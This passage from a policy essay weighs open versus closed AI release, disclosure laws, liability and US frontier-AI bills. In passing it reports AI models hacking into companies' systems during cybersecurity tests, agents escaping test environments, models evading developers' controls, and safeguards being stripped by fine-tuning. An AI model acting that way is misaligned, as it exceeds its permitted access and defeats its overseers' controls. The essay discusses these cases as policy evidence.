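Defenders reply that all this is also true of open-source software, which much of the internet runs on. Its maintainers can't recall an old version or make anyone install a new one, yet strangers read the code, report flaws and contribute fixes. Tse and colleagues cite scholars who expect the same of open AI, with security flaws found and fixed sooner. They also warn that the benefit is "not automatic", since somebody needs the skill to act on what others find. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, sat in OpenSSL, a public encryption library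 that many websites relied on, for about two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014.

The comparison with software is weaker for repairing faults than for finding them. A programmer can often point to the faulty line of code, replace it and explain why the replacement works. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way, so the usual repair is more training, and the unlearning results show that such repairs can be shallow. The incentive to install a repair also differs. A website's owner wants the fix for Heartbleed because the flaw exposes the owner, but someone who uses a model for fraud has a reason to keep the old copy. Updates can therefore protect willing users from accidents, but they do little to prevent misuse.

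Filtering dangerous material out of the training data protects a model more durably than patching it after training. In the studies that Tse and colleagues review, models trained on filtered data resisted later tampering far better than patched models, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, a filtered model may still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a document or through a search tool.

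On misuse, defenders rely on the argument by Kapoor and his co-authors that a release should be judged by the risk it adds. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little. This is persuasive for a model well behind the frontier, but much less so for the first of its kind. Tse and colleagues accept the principle and would scale precautions to the added risk, with the most extensive testing for open models that surpass closed ones. But they note that when each release is judged separately, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and released the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

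### Who answers for a modified model

The problem of many hands arises even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes an open model on ordinary medical records, a hosting company runs the modified model, and the model gives a patient dangerous advice. Tse and colleagues report that even benign, commonly used training data can weaken a model's safeguards. The original developer never saw the modified version, and the hosting company may never have tested it.

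European rules offer a partial answer. Tse and colleagues report that, under the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It isn't obvious that the medical firm would meet this test, because it has made the model slightly less safe without making it more capable. Tse and colleagues say nobody has settled who is responsible when people modify an open model for harmful purposes, and they don't answer the question themselves.

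Defenders of open development would divide responsibility according to control. The releaser would answer for the model as published, the modifier for the changes, and the host for the service it runs. Businesses that build products on free software already divide responsibility in roughly this way, and the rule is reasonable when every party is an identifiable company. It fails when the modifier is anonymous. Investigators can sometimes work out which base model a variant came from, or find a watermark in its weights, but a determined person can defeat both methods, and knowing the base model shows only who released it, not who modified it. Licence terms can also be lost when someone uploads an altered copy. Much of the practical control then passes to platforms such as Hugging Face, which would have to decide what to host and who can download it.

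The division also understates what the releaser can foresee. A developer can strip the safeguards from its own model before release and test the result, and research that Tse and colleagues cite finds that the gap between the protected and stripped versions widens as models grow. They consider such tests necessary before any open release at the frontier. A developer that has run one can hardly claim to be surprised when someone else removes the safeguards after release. If the law also required it to publish the result, a court would have a dated record of what the developer knew when it released the weights.

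## The case for closed development and limited disclosure

Defenders of closed development worry that if a developer published how its model behaves without safeguards, it would give a court useful evidence but also show attackers how much they could gain by removing those safeguards. Most defenders, including the leading laboratories, accept some disclosure but want control over who receives it. They argue that some findings help attackers and others help competitors, and that compulsory disclosure is costly and legally doubtful.

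### Findings that help attackers

The clearest recent case comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

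Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now, and because the flaws are mathematical, a software patch can't fix them. Organisations have to switch to different algorithms, which can take years, while a capable attacker might need only days to use a published method.

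But secrecy made the warning hard to interpret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusion before the joint statement. The National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Naming the affected algorithms would have reassured people who used different ones, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

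Outsiders can't check the finding either. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, notes that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the shared code and confirm that it recovers secret keys. In December, only people with confidential access could do such a check. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Confidential disclosure can therefore allow some independent checking. In this case it also gave the US government early knowledge of the weaknesses, and the NSA breaks foreign encryption as well as protecting American systems.

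The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. They may have a good security reason, since the dates could help an adversary work out which models were capable of the work. But without the dates, outsiders can't judge whether the companies reported as "promptly" as they say.

### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model or a finding delays attackers only if they can't get the same ability elsewhere. Commey models this condition mathematically. In the model, a laboratory has already built an AI system useful for both attack and defence, and an imaginary planner chooses the release policy that is best for society. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, training their own system or using a foreign one. Defenders, such as maintainers of public software, can also look for one, but often with less money. Opportunistic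 attackers mostly use whatever is cheap and public.

If the laboratory withholds its system, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random delay. Each group has a rate, λ, and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when their rate is the higher one, as it is here. That alone doesn't settle whether to release, because the planner also counts other benefits and harms:

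W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here W is social welfare, b is the flow of benefits from access, and H is the flow of expected harm. The discount rate ρ makes later years count for less. Harm grows with the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and with misuse by opportunists. The last term, I, is a one-off amount for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights.

Release adds most to the groups that would otherwise have waited longest for a substitute. After t years, the expected gain to a group is q × e^(−λt), where q is the system's usefulness to that group and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. With Commey's rates and q set at 1 for every group, release adds about 0.50 to defenders after one year, 0.39 to sophisticated adversaries, and nearly 1 to opportunists, who would have found almost no substitute. Much of the case for withholding therefore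 rests on keeping the system from people who could not have obtained it otherwise. The case is even stronger if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after one year.

Commey compares four policies, first at one set of illustrative values and then at 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Welfare is negative throughout, so the figure closest to zero is best.

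| Policy | When the model favours it | Welfare at the illustrative values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through a service | Severe opportunistic misuse, and adversaries slow to find substitutes | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Early access for chosen defenders, then open weights | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from eventual access | −1.067 | 31.3% |
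| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very low misuse | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the model, safeguards help even though sophisticated adversaries can remove them, because Commey assumes they still deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse. The shares in the last column are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions. Controlled access is best in 32.3 per cent of combinations under a wider range and in only 7.7 per cent under a narrower one. A laboratory could not use these figures to justify a particular release decision, but it could use the model to identify what it would have to measure first. Most of those quantities, including how long each group needs to find a substitute, have not been measured.

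Giving defenders early access works only if they finish installing protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With a one-year head start and Commey's main parameter values, the chance that they finish in time is about 70 per cent. If defenders install protection slowly and adversaries find substitutes quickly, that chance can fall to 11 per cent, and extending the head start hardly raises it.

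The case for withholding a system weakens if rivals release theirs anyway. Suppose a hostile state already has an equally good system, perhaps because a foreign company published one. Withholding then takes nothing from that state and deprives defenders of a tool. In Commey's analysis, withholding is still justified if the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the benefits it gives up. A rival's public release weakens even that justification, since opportunists can download the rival's system too. The main equations don't capture a public release well, because they treat the groups' waiting times as independent, whereas a release would end many people's wait on the same day.

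For a frontier system, though, that release usually hasn't happened yet. Commey reports a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even after a release, many people can't run the largest models. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Withholding may therefore give defenders a few months, but its value depends on whether they use that time.

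### Know-how and the race

The argument from competition more obviously serves the companies that make it, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a serious version in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A developer well ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead to work on safety. If it shares its source code and scientific advances, rivals catch up, and any precaution that causes delay may let one of them overtake it. Bostrom thought openness about capabilities might have the same effect. He was more favourable towards openness about safety measures and goals, so his argument supports secrecy about how a company trains its models much more strongly than secrecy about how it makes them safe.

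Evidence that informs the public can also help rival developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. The public has a strong interest in knowing how fast AI is speeding up its own development, but rivals would like to know which uses of AI produced the speed-up. METR saw the evidence, so the estimate doesn't rest on Anthropic's word alone, but other researchers can't check METR's reasoning in full.

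Rivals can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters later quoted an unnamed US official who said the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

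Whoever is right, distillation uses the outputs of the service that a company sells, and a system card would help little with it. The dispute is a reason to check customers' identities and limit bulk use. It matters for disclosure mainly if a law would require companies to publish agents' records, as Delangue proposes. Transcripts of a strong model at work are useful training material. A few from one incident would probably not help a competitor much, but routinely publishing all of them might help considerably.

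### What compliance costs

Industry groups argue that disclosure rules are expensive and that fifty states could each write different ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives little indication of what safety disclosures cost.

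CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Probably few of those laws concern frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would set national rules for frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of closely related state laws. Three laws can still cause wasted work, for example if each defines an incident differently and a company must report one event in three forms, but this problem is much smaller than the count of 131 suggests.

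A legislature can also exempt smaller companies from the most expensive duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Continuous outside assessment would apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. For companies of that size, audit fees are a minor expense, but they could lose far more from a delayed launch or from diverting the few employees who understand the models well enough to answer an auditor's questions.

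### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies as well as people. Courts are fairly lenient about requirements to disclose facts in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state could require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

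Some disclosures about AI are factual, such as a report that someone stole a model's weights or a count of the times a model helped a tester design a weapon. A statement of how much catastrophic risk a company considers acceptable is closer to an opinion on a disputed question, so a developer could argue that the First Amendment bars the state from compelling it. Confidential reporting might not avoid this problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to reports about risks to children that companies would have given California in confidence.

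This objection is therefore a reason to draft disclosure laws around facts. Doing so would sacrifice less than it might seem to, because a court or regulator judging a developer's conduct will find dated test results more useful than a statement of the company's philosophy of risk.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

Under the US Constitution, federal law can override, or "pre-empt", state law, but Congress has not passed a law that does so for frontier AI safety. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

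Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has since argued that a president can't cancel state laws by order. EPIC makes the same objection to a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July, under which federal regulation would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

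Federal pressure may still have influenced the states. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. A frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The main proposal in Congress has moved closer to the states' position. In June 2026 Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced the following month, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting.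 Obernolte's office presents this in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the original bill as pending in committee. That bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

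A federal floor would give developers one minimum standard but could leave most of the state-by-state variation they complain about. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective, even when a state law requires faster reports than the federal one but covers fewer incidents.

### When secrecy serves the company

A company can use a sound reason for secrecy as cover for a bad one. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) applies the standard economic idea that an agent acting for someone else, the principal, may pursue its own interests when the principal can't see what it does. The paper treats the public as the principal and the organisations that build or use automated decision systems as the agents. These organisations often say that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people cheat the system. Sometimes it would,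 but secrecy can also hide errors and bias, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is justified.

They therefore want courts and regulators to stop taking these claims at face value. They would begin with information that reveals little about how a system works, such as how often it makes each kind of mistake and whom the mistakes affect. If the pattern looked suspicious, the organisation would have to disclose more unless it could justify keeping the rest secret.

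Their subject is systems that evaluate people, such as software that screens job applicants, so the test applies to frontier safety only by analogy, though the conflict of interest carries over well. Commey notes that a company selling access to a closed model earns revenue and collects usage data whether or not the restriction delays any attackers, and may therefore restrict more than is good for society. It can also release too much, for instance to undercut a competitor, if other people bear the harm from misuse.

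The companies' decision to withhold their cryptographic methods looks justified under this test. Attackers would benefit from the methods, and the companies gain no obvious commercial advantage by hiding them from everyone except the government. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment are harder to judge because the stated reason, that the evidence would help other developers, is also a commercial one. The reason may still be true, but the commercial motive makes it important that METR had access to the evidence.

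A developer would have a much weaker case for withholding how many severe failures it found in testing and how many it had not fixed at release, because those counts would help an attacker or a rival very little. They could serve the same purpose as error rates in Cofone and Strandburg's scheme, provided the developer also reported how much testing it had done.

### Between publication and secrecy

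Cofone and Strandburg also argue that officials can vary disclosure by audience, detail and timing. Confidential reporting varies the audience. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would show the public less than full publication would, but give more information to people who could act on it. Developers would report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. Licensed verification bodies would assess the largest developers and could see unredacted records at any time. A body that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

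Voluntary confidential channels already exist. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Caputo and colleagues report that the Director of National Intelligence cited the accord in his statement on the cryptographic findings. Commey describes another channel, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July to verify software flaws found with AI and pass them to government and infrastructure operators. It had begun to receive and rank flaws, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed them.

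Redaction lets the public see a document without its most sensitive parts. The FRONTIER Act would allow developers to redact their transparency reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company could fit many embarrassing results into these categories. SB 53 provides a useful check by requiring developers to describe and justify any redactions as far as they safely can, and to keep the original document for five years. If a failure comes to light later, investigators can compare the two versions.

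Publication can also wait until the danger has passed. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw and allow time for a repair before publishing. Laboratories similarly limit early access to models. When OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, it said that only trusted testers would initially have its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Commey would tie the length of such delays to evidence of protection, such as tested patches, because a fixed date doesn't show that defenders are ready.

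A delay also needs an end, or it becomes permanent secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say in December whether or when they would publish their cryptographic methods. Publishing them once the two companies have moved to the new standards, which they are due to do by mid-2027, would not be safe, since many other organisations will still be using the old algorithms then. But the companies could publish the discovery dates well before the methods, which would let outsiders check how long they waited to tell the government.

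## The case that disclosure is too weak without duties and liability

Publishing the dates of the cryptographic discoveries would show how promptly Anthropic and OpenAI warned the government, but it would not require either company to take more care. Critics see the same weakness in every disclosure rule, because a developer can describe a danger fully and still expose other people to it. Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, argued this in a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They welcomed the companies' voluntary steps towards transparency but said these would not be enough without binding federal standards. They want the government to set the standards and independent auditors to check compliance.

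### A developer that warned of the danger

Anthropic has often warned that AI could go badly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, records that in 2023 the company warned Congress that within two to three years AI could make it possible to create biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three other co-founders also signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on the risk of human extinction from AI.

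On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the same centre released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and object that it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories within a week and reports that the share sale raised over $81 billion, so the company's warnings evidently did not deter investors.

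This is an imperfect test of whether candour is enough, because the signatories also accuse Anthropic of weakening its pledges "quietly", which is a complaint about disclosure. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index and led on information sharing, although its overall grade was only C+. The institute's chair and president both signed the statement. A defender of Anthropic could answer that less careful rivals would carry on if it stopped alone, but if so, that is a reason for a rule that binds all of them.

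### Why a warning may not protect anyone

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) is the best-known general critique of disclosure laws. The two law professors found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. One Illinois statute requires lenders to give borrowers a 71-word sentence on how to compute unearned finance charges. Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that people choose better when they have more information, but the research that Ben-Shahar and Schneider survey generally shows that the laws don't improve people's choices.

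Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure fails so often because lawmakers, companies and readers must all do many things right. If six steps each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all six would succeed only about 26 per cent of the time. For a frontier model, the legislature has to ask for the right facts, the developer has to test for them and report them clearly, and a reader has to notice the problem, understand it and be able to respond.

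They criticise only laws that make one party give another standard information to help with a decision, and they don't deny that information can be useful. Their criticism mostly doesn't apply to a detailed report to an expert regulator. The claim may be too strong even for the disclosure it covers. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that they ignore many situations where mandatory disclosure seems to work.

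*Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what they see. *Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, sets out ten limits of transparency and rejects the common assumption that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. An outside researcher might understand every page of a system card and still have no power to delay the model's release.

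The people at risk may have no decision to make either. A borrower who understands that a loan is bad can refuse it, but a company can't opt out of an attack by someone else's AI agents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that Anthropic has reported that some of its models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Even if those companies had read every document Anthropic published, they would have had no say in whether the tests went ahead.

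A regulator could act on their behalf if it had enough staff and the right powers. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and Merken and Scarcella say this power could cover a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. But an accurate warning makes a charge of deception harder to bring, and the commission would then have to show that the practice was unfair rather than deceptive.

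Disclosure can also make a risk look accepted. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that it can drive out better regulation. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law can claim to have dealt with the problem. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to ask which problems need a real regulatory response. California's experience is some evidence against their concern, since the state passed laws on auditors a year after SB 53. But the incidents of 2026 may have done more to prompt those laws than anything companies disclosed under SB 53.

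### A duty to take care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. In September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was discussing such a duty for AI developers with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that companies would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators had not published any text, and Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

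The demand for proof would weaken the incentive not to look for problems, because a company that ran few tests would have little to show the commerce secretary. Thorough test results would become a company's best defence. This works only if the duty covers dangers that a careful company would have found. If it covers only dangers the company knew about, the company does better not to look.

The proposal's prospects are poor. President Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules, and the talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Lawmakers from both parties have since formed a caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

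### Paying for the harm

Liability lets people harmed by an AI system sue its developer for damages, even if they were never customers. Under a negligence rule, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they need only show that the system caused the harm. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control. On 7 October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

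A negligence case depends largely on what the developer knew and did, so the company has a reason to publicise its precautions and hide any warnings that its managers ignored. Strict liability weakens that motive, because the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careful. It also gives the company a reason to warn potential victims early, since it pays less if there is less damage. But under either rule the company gains if nobody can connect its model to the harm, and often only the company has the records that would prove the connection.

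The main objection is that liability makes companies more secretive. Lawyers who expect a lawsuit may tell staff to write less down, or to avoid tests whose results would look bad in court. The law can reduce this problem without abandoning liability. Courts can treat missing records as evidence against the company, and a legislature can bar plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence if it was filed promptly, while letting them prove the same facts in other ways. This protection would have to be narrow, or companies would put their most damaging facts in the report to keep them out of court.

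### Licences and the power to stop work

A licensing system would forbid developers from training or releasing a frontier model until an official approved it. Developers would have a strong reason to supply whatever the application required, because an omission could prevent the launch. They would have an equally strong reason to present their results favourably and, once licensed, to keep quiet about later findings that might lead officials to revoke the licence.

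A licence required only for public release would not have covered the internal research model that drove the Hugging Face breach. Requiring a licence before training would cover such a model, but officials would have nothing to test yet, so they would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models.

The power to halt work can apply at any stage, but it gives developers more to lose by reporting bad news. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to some congressional offices would partly address this by making outside evaluators responsible for reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk, and that developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on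 the results. If developers could also choose their evaluators, an evaluator hoping for repeat business would have a reason to be lenient.

Under the same draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates complained these terms would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft left out some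 measures Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz replies that a company shows what it would accept by circulating a bill.

The word "imminent" matters most for disclosure. An evaluator might be sure that a model could help someone build a weapon, but be unable to show that anyone was about to try. A lower threshold would let the government act on evidence about the model alone, though it would also give developers more reason to avoid producing such evidence.

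### Proposals that combine disclosure with duties

Most people who want binding duties would also keep disclosure. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released the framework that combines the two most fully (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set safety standards, including for open models. Government and outside testers would then examine models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance.

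| Proposal | What others would learn | What developers would have to do | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks and critical safety incidents | Undergo audits, with continuous assessment for the largest developers | Suspend a model |
| Senate negotiators' plan | Proof of precautions, when the commerce secretary asks | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | Block a release, subject to challenge in court |
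| Cantwell's framework | Risks, precautions and safety incidents | Meet NIST standards and undergo testing and audits | Undecided; possibly civil or criminal penalties |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risks that evaluators find | Undergo periodic evaluation | Block a model above a high threshold of harm |

Congress could also add a federal duty of care while removing some state disclosure requirements, since the Senate plan and Anthropic's draft would both override some state AI laws. The twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

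Supporters of disclosure reply, as Bommasani and colleagues argue, that regulators need the evidence it produces. The twenty organisations think the incidents of summer 2026 have already shown the need for binding rules. They may be right, but NIST can know that agents can escape a test environment without knowing how secure the environment must be or how to measure its security. A duty to prove safety would place more of that work on developers, although officials would still need to know enough to judge the proof.

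Detailed standards can also go out of date. Cantwell's framework would have NIST revise them as risks change, which would work only if the agency could keep pace with developers. A duty of care is more adaptable because the meaning of "reasonable" can change with the technology, but a developer might not know what the duty required until a court ruled.

American courts don't have to treat industry custom as the legal standard of care. If they did, companies could also keep that standard low by all taking the same weak precautions. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned the crews of a storm, even though few tugs had such radios. To reach a similar judgement about an AI developer, a court would need to know which precautions were available at the time, and rival companies' system cards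 could help show that.

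## When a profit-seeking developer gains by hiding safety problems

A court can learn from rival companies' system cards only if those companies publish bad results as well as good ones. A seller that cares only about profit would do this without a legal duty in some conditions, but frontier AI meets those conditions poorly. The seller would publish because buyers would otherwise assume that the results it withheld were bad.

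### How silence can give a bad product away

Suppose five developers each know their own model's score on a safety test, and the scores are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Customers can't see the scores but will pay more for a safer model. If no developer publishes, customers assume that each model is average and value it at 50. The developers with 70 and 90 would be undervalued, so they publish. The unpublished scores now average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends when only the developer with the lowest score is silent and customers can infer its score from its silence.

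Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derived the result from a model in which buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the result doesn't require competition. In his example, a single seller has a box of between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller says only that there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. This matters for AI because a developer that is briefly alone at the frontier has no rival for customers to compare it with.

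The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the facts and draw the right conclusion from silence. The seller must also be able to reveal the facts at no cost, in a form that others can check, and must be unable to lie. Grossman's example of a checkable claim is the weight of a diamond, which the seller can guarantee in writing. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world can't be checked, because "best" is undefined. A model's score on a public test is like the diamond's weight, but a statement that the model is safe is closer to the doctor's claim.

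When quality is too hard to check, Grossman suggests a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers would then take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay its customers if its agents damaged their systems.

A small loss from publishing is enough to stop the unravelling early. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that customers know every developer has a score, and that a developer loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing. If everyone below some cutoff stays silent, customers value a model without a published score at half the cutoff. A developer at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so the cutoff minus 10 must equal half the cutoff. The cutoff is therefore 20, and every developer below it stays silent. The loss might be lawyers' time or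 a secret that rivals would learn, and a company has reason to exaggerate it, as Cofone and Strandburg warn about trade secrets generally.

Information can also become outdated. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models sellers whose observations are accurate but of different ages. When certifying an observation costs something, sellers certify recent observations and stay silent about sufficiently old ones. A developer that last tested its model three versions ago is in much the same position as a seller with an old observation, so customers should be wary of a test result without a date.

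### When outsiders can't tell whether the company looked

Customers often don't know whether a developer has information about the safety of its AI system. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company earns. One explanation is that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a modern version of Dye's model, which also applies to safety tests.

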